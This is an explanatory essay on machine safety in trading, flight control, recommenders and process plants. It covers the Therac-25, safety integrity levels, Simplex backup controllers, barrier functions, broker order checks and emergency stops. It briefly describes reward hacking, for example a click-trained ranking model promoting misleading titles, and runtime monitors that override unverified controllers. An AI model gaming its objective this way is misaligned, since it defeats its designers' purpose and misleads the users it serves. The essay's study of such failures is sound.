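# Machine agency outside AI: safety in automated trading, embedded control, recommender systems and industrial automation

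## Four fields that gave machines power to act

In automated trading, embedded control, recommender systems and industrial automation, machines select and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Trading programs buy and sell shares and currencies. Embedded controllers, small computers inside larger products, move the control surfaces of aircraft and operate the brakes of cars. Recommender systems pick the videos, posts or goods that a person sees first, and industrial controllers run refineries, power stations and assembly lines. These machines have agency only in the limited sense that they measure, select and act, which doesn't require wishes or understanding.

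Engineers in these fields have dealt with runaway programs, faulty sensors and badly chosen targets for decades, mostly without thinking of their work as artificial intelligence. AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems, developed largely separately and ran into several of the same problems.

### One decision from each field

Suppose a fund wants to sell 60 million US dollars for Japanese yen. Offering the whole sum at once would move the price against the fund, so it uses an execution algorithm, a program that buys or sells a fixed amount on a client's instructions. This example comes from *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The simplest type splits the "parent order" into "child orders" of $1 million and sends about one a minute for an hour. Current versions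 vary the timing at random, because other traders can spot a regular pattern, and they may run ahead of or behind schedule to get a better price. The client sets the amount, the duration and usually a price limit, and the program chooses when to make each sale.

A flight computer can act by blocking a pilot's command. In the normal control mode of the Airbus A350, the pilot cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, and must keep steady force on the control to hold any bank beyond 33 degrees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the design in a notice of proposed *Special Conditions* (2013) and added a requirement that the limiter still let the pilot reach 66 degrees with the wing flaps up, or 60 degrees with them down, so that emergency manoeuvres remain possible. In a level turn, the wings must carry the aircraft's weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a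 bank of 60 degrees doubles the load and one of 66 degrees raises it to about 2.5 times.

When a clip ends on a video service, a ranking model chooses what plays next. Typically, another program first narrows a catalogue of millions of videos to a few hundred candidates. The model then uses records of what this viewer and similar viewers did before to estimate how likely the viewer is to click on each candidate, or how long they will watch it. Software plays the candidate with the highest score, and no employee reviews the choice. The service records how long the viewer watches, and engineers use those records to train the next version of the model.

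In a chemical plant, a controller might keep the liquid in a tank at 80 degrees by adjusting a valve on a steam pipe. If the sensor reads 76, the controller subtracts the reading from the target, opens the valve a little further and reads the sensor again a moment later. It repeats this all day, and the operators in the control room check the valve mainly when an alarm sounds.

### The feedback loop and its vocabulary

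The tank shows most plainly the feedback loop that all four machines share: measure something, compare it with an objective, act, and measure again. Process engineers write the comparison as an error, *e* = *r* − *y*, where *r* is the target and *y* the measurement. Most loops in process plants turn the error into an action by some form of PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

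*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

Here *u* is the valve opening. The first term responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants, and if they set the first too high, the valve overcorrects and the temperature swings back and forth. A loop can therefore do damage even with the right target and a working sensor.

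The simple execution algorithm compares the amount it has sold with a schedule, under which half should be sold after thirty minutes. Other algorithms are designed to reduce implementation shortfall, the gap between the average price they obtain and the market price when the order began. According to the BIS, every design involves a trade-off, so someone has to decide which problems matter most. Selling slowly moves the price less but exposes the client for longer to price changes from other causes, and an algorithm that waits for good prices may never finish the order.

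Markets and video services also differ from the tank in that their feedback comes through people or other machines. Other traders react to each order, and what people watch depends partly on what the model has already shown them. The machine's measurements therefore partly reflect its own earlier actions.

A few terms recur in all four fields. The controller is the part of a system that reads measurements and chooses actions. Its objective is the quantity that designers build or train it to maximize or hold steady. Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Recommender companies care, at least in part, about whether people find the service worthwhile, and as a proxy they can record engagement: clicks, watch time, comments and shares. A thermometer reading is a proxy too, but it is much closer to the temperature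 it stands in for.

Machine authority is the range of actions a system may take without a person approving each one. A system can have wide authority over some decisions and little over others. For example, an execution algorithm may be free to choose when to sell but not to sell more than a set amount.

A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system without it causing harm. Many industrial plants have one, with the heat off and the valves in a known position, but an aircraft in flight does not. An execution algorithm that stops halfway through a sale is harder to classify, because its client still holds the unsold half and bears the loss if the price falls.

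Two further terms come from AI research. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what its designers or users intend. Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose, as when a ranking model trained on clicks ranks misleading titles highly because people click on them. A plant engineer would more likely call this fault a bad specification.

### How machine authority grew

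Factories delegated small decisions to machines long before they had computers. *Development of the PID controller* (Bennett, 1993) uses a US government survey to estimate that American firms sold more than 75,000 automatic controllers between 1925 and 1935. Each could move a valve or similar device without an operator's approval, but changing its behaviour meant adjusting or rebuilding hardware.

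The programmable logic controller, or PLC, loosened that restriction. Car plants of the 1960s ran their machinery through panels of electrical relays, which were hard to maintain and alter. Engineers at General Motors' Hydra-matic division wrote a specification for a "standard machine controller" that would survive a factory floor, keep its program through a power failure of up to twelve hours, and accept new programs easily. According to Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs*, three firms delivered machines between June and November 1969, and all three met the specification. The factory staff preferred the Modicon 084, chiefly because its programs used ladder logic, a notation modelled on relay diagrams that ordinary electricians could read. The other two required Boolean expressions. By 1972 customers had installed roughly 2,000 PLCs. The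 first PLCs did little that relays had not already done, but they made it cheaper for a plant to give a machine new rules and changed which staff could check those rules.

In digital fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the actuators, replacing direct mechanical linkage. Airbus introduced the system widely on the A320 in 1988, after an earlier form had flown on Concorde. It let designers build limits on bank, pitch, speed and load into the controls. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) reports an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with such protection. The figure comes from a manufacturer, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the limits, because those generations differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

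Existing airworthiness rules had no adequate standard for a computer that overrides a pilot, so the FAA wrote special conditions for the A320 and several later Airbus models. It received one comment on the A350 limits, which supported them, and adopted them unchanged. In 2014 the FAA asked an advisory committee to recommend general standards, but in February 2023 it was still approving these protections by special condition.

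Recommender systems began in the early 1990s, when researchers who had more email and newsgroup messages than anyone could read developed collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from other people's judgements. At first, people rated items deliberately and the program sorted a list for them. Commercial services later replaced most of the ratings with recorded behaviour, such as watch time, and played the top item automatically.

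For a long time, people could delay the trades that machines proposed. Automated Trading Desk, a firm in Charleston, South Carolina, began in 1989 with a plan to sell execution algorithms to investment managers. MacKenzie (2016), in *A Material Political Economy*, reports that it found no manager willing to be the first customer, so it began trading on its own behalf. By 1990 its programs could send orders straight to the New York Stock Exchange. The "specialist" there, the designated trader for each share, could set the terminal to hold orders until someone pressed the enter key, and could wait for a convenient moment to press it.

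Regulation did much to end that stage. In 2001 US exchanges finished switching from pricing shares in sixteenths of a dollar to pricing them in cents. The gap between buying and selling prices, from which market-makers earn their living, soon fell to one cent for most heavily traded shares. That was too little to support human traders, but firms using computers could still profit. At its peak the Charleston firm handled almost one in ten shares traded in the United States. Currency trading is less automated. The BIS estimated in 2020 that execution algorithms accounted for 10–20% of trading for immediate delivery, or $200–400 billion a day.

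### Speed and the power to overrule

The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude, and each row describes the ordinary case.

| Field | What the machine decides | How fast | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | When, where and at what price to place each order | Microseconds in the fastest trading; an hour or more to complete one large order | The client or provider can pause or cancel; share exchanges can halt trading |
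| Embedded control (airliner) | How far to move the control surfaces, and which commands to cut short | Many times a second | The pilot, but only inside the limits while the protections work |
| Recommender systems | Which item to put first | A fraction of a second per request | The viewer can choose something else; the company can change the ranking |
| Industrial automation | How far to open a valve, when to start or stop a machine | Milliseconds for machinery; seconds or minutes for slow processes | An operator can take manual control; a protection layer, a safeguard independent of the controller, can shut the process down |

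The last column looks more reassuring than it should, because it leaves out time. MacKenzie recounts that while Automated Trading Desk was trying to make its systems faster, a young programmer accidentally swapped a plus sign and a minus sign in the code that tracked the firm's holdings. Instead of keeping the holdings near zero, the program doubled them again and again. The programmer noticed and pressed the stop button after 52 seconds, by which time the firm had lost $3 million. The firm had earlier removed automatic checks that would have caught the error early, because the checks caused delay.

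A person had full power to overrule that program and did so about as quickly as anyone could. In the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, many firms' programs were acting at once. Flight computers raise the opposite difficulty, because they enforce their limits even against the pilot's commands. Airbus notes that certain combinations of failures can disable some or all of these protections, which returns wider authority to the crew when much else has gone wrong.

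### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), recognized the problem of speed decades before these events. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine must stay under control because people made it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. People might in principle understand any machine eventually, but if they understand it only after it has finished its task, they are too late to prevent harm. An off switch is not enough either, because the operator also needs information about what the machine is doing. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient who has sound muscles but falls over because his limbs send back no sense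 of their position.

The article also warns that people can give a machine the wrong purpose. In Wiener's example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points, if the scoring rules leave out what the country cares about. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere once the action has begun, "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one they want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

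Wiener cited no accidents to support these thought experiments. His conclusion applies only to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for correction, a condition that later quotations tend to omit. This leaves two remedies, which are to get the purpose right or to preserve the power to interfere. Flight and plant engineers have put much of their effort into preserving that power through limits and shutdown systems, while alignment research starts from getting the purpose right.

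Wiener can be considered an ancestor of both control engineering and AI safety. His bottle factory is an example of reward hacking, though he did not use the term. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, notes a strong overlap between his paper and the themes of that online forum, which hosted much early discussion of AI risk. This resemblance does not establish that the later writers took their ideas from Wiener.

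### Why practitioners did not call it AI

The common explanation that people stop calling a technique AI once it works fits route planning and chess programs, which began as AI research and became plain software, but it explains little about plant control, which was never called AI. Tens of thousands of automatic controllers were in service before AI got its name in the mid-1950s, and the people who built and maintained them already had their own institutions. In *Process Control*, Åström lists several, including a journal called *Instruments*, an engineers' committee on industrial instruments and regulators from 1936, and the ISA, a society founded in 1946 for instrument technicians and plant operators, some of whom had no access to other professional bodies.

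Different institutions kept their own vocabularies. Plant engineers speak of "operational technology", which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. The definition would cover much of robotics but does not mention intelligence. Regulators also divided the field by what a machine does and where. Two of their requirements apply whether or not the program learns: the FAA asks whether a bank limiter leaves enough room for an emergency turn, and European financial rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to stop all their transactions at once.

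The makers of the first PLCs also had a commercial reason to avoid the word "computer" with customers. In the late 1960s, a computer installation in a factory typically meant a "$200,000 headache", in the words of Control Engineering. The name Modicon stood for "modular digital controller". The term "artificial intelligence" would probably not have reassured plant managers who were already afraid of computers. The machines' success then made them easy to overlook. *Computer Control*, by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, notes that many control computers are embedded in other products and so stay "hidden" from the user.

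Trading firms came from a different background again. One founder of Automated Trading Desk was an academic economist and the other taught statistics, and they had earlier built an equation to predict horse races. Like that equation, their first share-price model was a linear regression. A later model used discriminant analysis, a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936, to estimate whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same. Many people would now call both methods machine learning, so trading gained the label later rather than losing it. In an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a consultant who learned the craft in trading writes of "The Field We Now Call AI" and urges its newcomers to copy the layers of testing and risk control that traders built to survive.

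### Where the separation breaks down

Recommender systems fit this account worst. Their engineers have used machine learning for most of the field's history. Many trained in it, and many now call their work AI. They differ from AI safety researchers more in their employers and daily concerns than in their techniques.

Trading lies somewhere in between, and the evidence on its present state is thin. In 2020 the BIS found only limited use of machine learning in currency execution algorithms. Firms mostly used it offline to tune parameters and seldom let it alter a program's decision rules during live trading, perhaps because rules altered this way are hard to explain, reproduce and test. More recently Irene Aldridge, who wrote a textbook on high-frequency trading, said in an interview for Robinson, *How Trading Is Becoming Autonomous*, that a few organizations were trading very successfully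 with AI agents, programs that pursue an objective and adapt as they go. Aldridge runs such a system and hopes to expand it, which is a reason to treat this account with caution. The further claim that these agents trade mostly against people is hard to reconcile with MacKenzie's finding that algorithms already dominated the US share market by 2016.

The separation is clearest in flight and plant control, where engineers still write most of the rules by hand and other engineers can read them. Wiener feared that programming would remove from the designer's mind "an effective understanding" of the machine's steps. This concern applies less to a bank limiter or a page of ladder logic than to a ranking model with millions of learned parameters.

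## Safety limits kept separate from the controller

Engineers may miss errors in a controller even when they can read every rule in it. Many therefore rely on a separate protection layer, rather than the controller that does the optimizing, to keep the system safe. This layer checks a few measurements against fixed limits and blocks the controller or takes over when a measurement crosses its limit.

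Separate safeguards cost money and aren't needed on most days, so manufacturers have a reason to omit them. One manufacturer of radiotherapy machines left them out in the early 1980s.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) brought the computer-controlled Therac-25 to market in late 1982. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which it converted to X-rays for deeper ones. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the causes from lawsuits and regulators' files.

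An earlier model, the Therac-20, was based on a machine that hospitals had used without a computer. It kept that machine's mechanical interlocks, which prevent operation unless the parts are safely arranged, and had separate circuits to monitor the beam. On the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these checks and omitted some of the hardware safeguards.

One of the fatal software errors depended on how fast the operator typed. After the operator entered the beam type and energy, the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. It should have checked for corrections throughout that time, but it cleared a flag too early and stopped checking. A practised operator could go back, change X-rays to electrons and return to the command line within the eight seconds. Another routine, running at the same time, read the correction and moved the turntable, which held the equipment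 for each beam type, to the electron position. The beam was still set for X-rays, and no part of the software compared the beam settings with the turntable position.

This happened twice at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, three weeks apart in 1986. When AECL reproduced the fault, it measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, where a normal treatment delivers about 200. Other clinics obtained very different figures, so nobody knows the exact doses. The software had a shutdown for high doses, but it triggered only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.

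The Therac-20 had the same software error but had injured no one. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, noticed that fuses and breakers on its Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using the machine, and then not for months. He traced the shutdowns to the odd ways beginners edited their entries. Each time, the protective circuits had kept the beam off. This is unusually direct evidence for separate safeguards, because both machines ran the faulty code and the Therac-20's hardware prevented injuries. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a property of the whole system and that software that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another.

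AECL was slow to restore the missing protection. Canada's radiation regulator asked for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, after two overdoses. Four more overdoses followed. When a Vancouver clinic added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant. After the second Tyler overdose, the company told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch under it with tape. Nine months later, a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington.

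The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single high pulse, whatever the software was doing. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency could not be certain that anyone had found every dangerous software error, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. Thirty years later, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants, and often controls the hardware backups that remain.

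### Safety instrumented systems

Process plants have a formal method for keeping safety limits separate from the controller, set out in two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to refineries, chemical works and similar plants. The separate system, called a safety instrumented system, has a sensor, a logic solver (usually a small dedicated computer) that compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, often a valve, that brings the process to a safe state.

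A controller that holds a tank at 80 degrees by adjusting a steam valve will keep adding steam if its sensor sticks at 76. A safety system would have its own thermometer, logic solver and second valve on the steam pipe, and would close that valve when the liquid reached, say, 95 degrees. Engineers commonly choose a valve that needs power or air pressure to stay open, so that losing either one also cuts off the steam.

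The standards assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. For functions needed no more than about once a year, each level is a range of average failure probability.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Roughly how often it fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 time in 100 and 1 in 10 |
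| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 time in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Functions that work more often or continuously have bands of dangerous failures per hour instead.

A safety valve that has stuck open gives no sign of it until someone tests the valve or the plant needs it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. Suppose that one channel, meaning a sensor, logic solver and valve together, has such failures at a rate *λ* of 2 in a million per hour, and that technicians test it once a year, so the interval *T* is 8,760 hours. The probability that the channel has failed by time *t* after a test is about *λt*. It rises from zero to 0.0175 just before the next test, and its average is half of that:

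*λT* / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The channel would fail about once in 114 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. Now add a second identical channel, so that either one can cut off the steam. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time *t* is (*λt*)², and the average over the year is:

(*λT*)² / 3 ≈ 0.0001

Squaring 0.0088 gives about 0.00008, which is too low even for independent channels, because both are least reliable at the same time, just before the annual test.

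Real channels are seldom fully independent. The same vapour may corrode both sensors, or one technician may calibrate both wrongly on the same afternoon. One fault that disables several safeguards at once is a common-cause failure. A simple model assigns a fraction *β* of all failures to shared causes. If *β* is 5%, the average becomes:

((1 − *β*)*λT*)² / 3 + *βλT* / 2 ≈ 0.00009 + 0.00044 = 0.00053

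Only one failure in twenty has a shared cause, but shared causes now account for more than four fifths of the result. In this model, a third identical channel would reduce the total only to about 0.00044. Testing both channels every six months would help more, reducing it to 0.00024, and sensors of different types might reduce *β*. If *β* were 10%, the two-channel figure would be about 0.00096. Engineers often have to estimate *β* from checklists and limited field data, so they may know it less well than the other inputs, even though it matters most here.

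Extra channels also cause more false alarms, because when either of two sensors can stop the plant, a fault in either may stop it needlessly. Many plants therefore install three channels and stop the plant only when at least two detect a hazard. If the channels fail independently, this arrangement has an average failure probability of about 0.0003, three times that of the two-channel design, but one bad reading no longer stops the plant.

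This arithmetic applies to hardware that wears out or breaks, not to design errors. Two channels running the same faulty program will fail together on the same input, so *β* for that fault is effectively 100%. IEC 61508 handles software errors mainly by setting requirements for how developers specify, write and test programs, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

### Multiplying the layers

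Most plants have several safeguards against the same accident. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, set out a method called layer-of-protection analysis in a 2001 book. Analysts estimate how often something goes wrong that could lead to the accident, then multiply by each safeguard's probability of failure to estimate how often the accident would happen.

Suppose the tank's temperature control fails once in ten years. An alarm then alerts an operator, who fails to prevent overheating one time in ten. Behind the operator is the single-channel safety system from the example above. The estimated frequency of overheating is:

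0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.0088 = 0.000088 per year

That is about once in 11,000 years. But suppose the alarm takes its reading from the safety system's sensor, and this sensor accounts for 0.004 of the 0.0088. When it fails, the operator gets no alarm and the steam stays on. Those cases contribute 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0004 per year, and the remaining cases add about 0.00005. The tank would overheat about once in 2,200 years, five times as often as the simple product gives, although every individual probability is unchanged.

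Sharing a sensor with the controller is worse. If that sensor sticks at 76 degrees, the controller keeps adding steam while the alarm and safety system both receive a reading of 76, so the fault that starts the accident also disables both safeguards. This is a major reason to keep a safety system's sensors and valves separate from the ordinary controls. A deliberate attack could also make the controls and safeguards fail together. In 2017, the Triton malware targeted a plant's safety controllers.

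AECL's own calculations for the Therac-25 had more basic flaws. In March 1983 the company drew up a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into combinations of smaller failures. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner note that AECL left out programming errors because it assumed testing had reduced them, and that it didn't justify the number. A later analysis included software but applied one generic failure rate to all software events. Leveson and Turner compared this to assigning the same rate to every possible failure of a car.

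Leveson is now sceptical of such calculations in general. Over thirty years of investigating software-related accidents and reading reports on them, Leveson found that in every case a probabilistic assessment had persuaded decision makers that the accident could not occur. The article recommends the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the following 54 years, it lost no submarines that were in the programme.

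Accident investigators see a biased sample because nobody investigates plants where the estimate was sound and nothing happened. The submarine record is impressive, but it comes from one organization with unusual discipline and money. Calculation can also expose a weakness, as it does for the two-channel safety system. Leveson and Turner agreed that fault trees help engineers find paths to failure even when the probabilities are doubtful. These methods seem most useful for comparing designs, and they give much weaker grounds for believing that a particular machine will fail once in 100 billion uses.

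### Backup controllers for machines that cannot stop

An aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight, so its protection layer must be able to fly it, at least briefly. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general design for this, called the Simplex architecture. The machine normally runs on a complex controller that performs better but that engineers cannot fully verify, while a simple controller that they can analyse thoroughly stands by. Decision logic switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state that the simple controller could not recover from.

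A standard test problem is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Engineers calculate a set of positions, speeds and angles from which the simple controller can still bring the pole upright without running the cart off its track. They can describe this set as an ellipsoid:

*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1

*x* lists the position, angle and their rates of change, and *P* is a matrix that engineers calculate in advance. The decision logic computes the left-hand side many times a second and switches controllers as the value approaches 1. The logic needs no information about how the complex controller works or why it has gone wrong. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as a practical example, because its backup flight controller drew on the control laws of the older 747.

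An alternative is to have several teams write the same program separately and take a vote among their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach in a 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independent programs would have, so writing them separately did not remove the common cause. Sha also argued that dividing a fixed budget among several complex programs leaves less effort to make each one reliable, whereas a simple backup needs less effort to get right.

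Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for designs that monitor an unverified controller during operation and override it when necessary. In 2014 the US Air Force began fielding one such design, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on the F-16. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path is about to enter a safety margin above the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It can rescue a pilot who is disoriented or unconscious, and it has saved more than ten pilots.

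Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If their automatic ground collision avoidance system intervened early, it could spoil a mission or lead them to switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, and made the system wait until almost the last moment. This leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position. A safeguard with authority over the controls can also cause an accident by acting on a false reading, as MCAS did when it pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft.

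### The smallest correction

Simplex replaces one controller with another. A control barrier function instead lets the main controller continue and changes its command only as much as safety requires. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern form of the method in a series of papers from 2014. Engineers define a safety margin *h*(*x*) that is positive in safe conditions and zero at the boundary. If the controller proposes an action *u*des, a filter selects the nearest action that meets a constraint:

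*u*\* = arg min ‖*u* − *u*des‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

The rate d*h*/d*t* depends on the action *u*. The constraint allows the margin to shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant *α* sets how quickly the machine may approach the boundary.

For a car at distance *d* from a stationary obstacle, with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the margin is the distance left over after stopping:

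*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*a*)

The car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second if its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. With *α* set to 0.5 per second and the car still travelling at that speed, the filter forbids acceleration at 65 metres from the obstacle, requires at least half braking at 45 metres and requires full braking at 25 metres. Beyond 65 metres, it passes on gentle commands unchanged.

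Under stated conditions, engineers can prove that a car that starts with a positive margin will keep one. The proof assumes that the real car behaves like the one in the equations, but on ice its brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second. It would then need 100 metres to stop, and the filter would demand no braking until 65 metres remained. The filter also needs a correct distance measurement, so sharing a camera with the main controller creates another common cause of failure. For machines more complicated than this car, finding a suitable *h* is often the hardest part.

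### Limits on orders

In share trading, a broker's checks on orders act as an interlock. Some brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier, bypassing those checks. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders before they reach it. According to *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, the rule effectively ended this "naked" access.

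The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains the required limits. A broker must reject orders that would take a customer past a pre-set credit limit, or the broker itself past a capital limit. It must also catch orders that have an unreasonable price or size or appear to be duplicates. Brokers may have to check orders together over a short period as well as one at a time, because a runaway program can send thousands of orders that each look normal. The rule covers orders from both people and programs. The checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to carry out the trade.

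The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires a broker to keep safety limits under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A broker may use another company's software, but that company must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. Only the broker can raise a customer's credit limit during the day. A firm with direct market access can no longer remove its automatic checks to save time, as Automated Trading Desk once did.

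Separation is weaker when a broker trades with its own money, because the same firm sets the limit and profits from the trade. Supervisors then look for separation among the firm's staff. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), by bank and market regulators from ten countries and the European Union, warns against letting developers test their own code or put it into live use. It also recommends several kinds of control at different points, from testing before launch to limits on live orders, and says risk managers outside the trading desk should have the power to delay or refuse activity.

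Plant standards specify how often a safeguard may fail. Rule 15c3-5 does not, and it leaves the size of a credit limit to the broker's reasonable judgement. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its annual oversight report for 2026, describes several failings. Some firms set limits that make little sense for their business, exclude certain types of order from price checks, or have no procedure to ensure that a temporary increase expires. Others run several stand-alone controls without adding up a customer's activity across them, so a customer can stay within every limit while the total becomes excessive. Some let an exchange choose the thresholds. Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 to settle SEC charges under the rule, according to Mondaq.

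### Retail customers with AI agents

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account. The safeguards Robinhood (2026) listed include spending controls, limited account access, order previews and a way to disable an agent instantly. The agent can trade only in a dedicated account, though it can read data from all the customer's accounts, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell. Customers can require approval for each trade or let the agent trade without it.

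The dedicated account most resembles a hardware interlock. If the agent can spend only the money in that account, the cap holds even when the agent misreads an instruction or acts on a false news story. Trade-by-trade approval depends on the customer's attention, and the customer can switch off the approval requirement.

In a letter dated 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about these services. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's legal duties. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. The letter does not mention Rule 15c3-5. They requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a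 post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

The existing rule covers automated orders, so a broker with market access must check an agent's orders like any others. However, the required financial limits mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent could lose a customer's entire $5,000 through a series of small, reasonably priced trades without breaching any of them.

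SEC staff say that the rule does not apply to a broker that reaches exchanges only through another broker. The broker with access must set a credit limit for its customer, which here is the retail broker rather than the individual investor, so the rule would not require a separate credit limit for any one person's agent. Whether this applies to a given order depends on how the retail broker routes it.

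It is less clear who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that Robinhood told Finance Magnates that customers are "solely responsible" for how agents are built and what they do. Atkins had said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. elmerdata.ai observes that this principle is hard to apply when a broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects them.

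Robinhood made that defence harder to sustain in late September, when it began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, with a choice of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users can cap how much an agent trades at a time. Robinhood maintains that hosting the agents is not financial advice and compares their suggestions to those of a friend or the internet. But Robinhood selected the models and built the service, and the agents place orders, which a friend does not usually do.

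The rollout also creates a risk of common-cause failure, which account limits cannot prevent. In the demonstration Roberts saw, customers chose among three models. If many customers' agents use the same model and respond to the same news, they may all sell at once while each stays within its own limit. The lawmakers asked the SEC whether it had assessed this risk.

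## Emergency stops, kill switches and trading halts

A protection layer can enforce only the limits that someone thought to set. When a machine does harm within its limits, or the limits fail, a person or another machine has to stop it. Cutting the power, the obvious method, can leave a heavy roller spinning. Similarly, a trading firm that stops its programs may still hold billions of dollars of shares it never meant to buy.

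### The emergency stop button

The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850:2015) covers emergency stops on factory machines. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must override every other function in every operating mode. The stop must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not restart the machine.

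The standard also requires that a person be able to press the button without first considering the effects, so the designer has to work out in advance how to stop the machine without creating a new hazard. For instance, a magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a tool cuts it. If the emergency stop switched off the magnet, the metal could fly out, so the chuck may need to stay powered while everything else stops.

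A related standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes.

| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Yes |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | No |

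According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, the choice between stop categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine. *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, says category 2 is only for changes of operating mode.

Suppose the surface of a roller moves at 3 metres per second. If the power is cut and friction slows the roller by 0.5 metres per second every second, it takes six seconds to stop, and 9 metres of material pass over it. If the motor can brake it six times as hard, it stops in one second, after 1.5 metres. A Category 1 stop, which uses the motor to brake before cutting the power, is then much safer, provided the motor's controller still works. If a fault in that controller caused the emergency, cutting the power may be the only stop designers can rely on.

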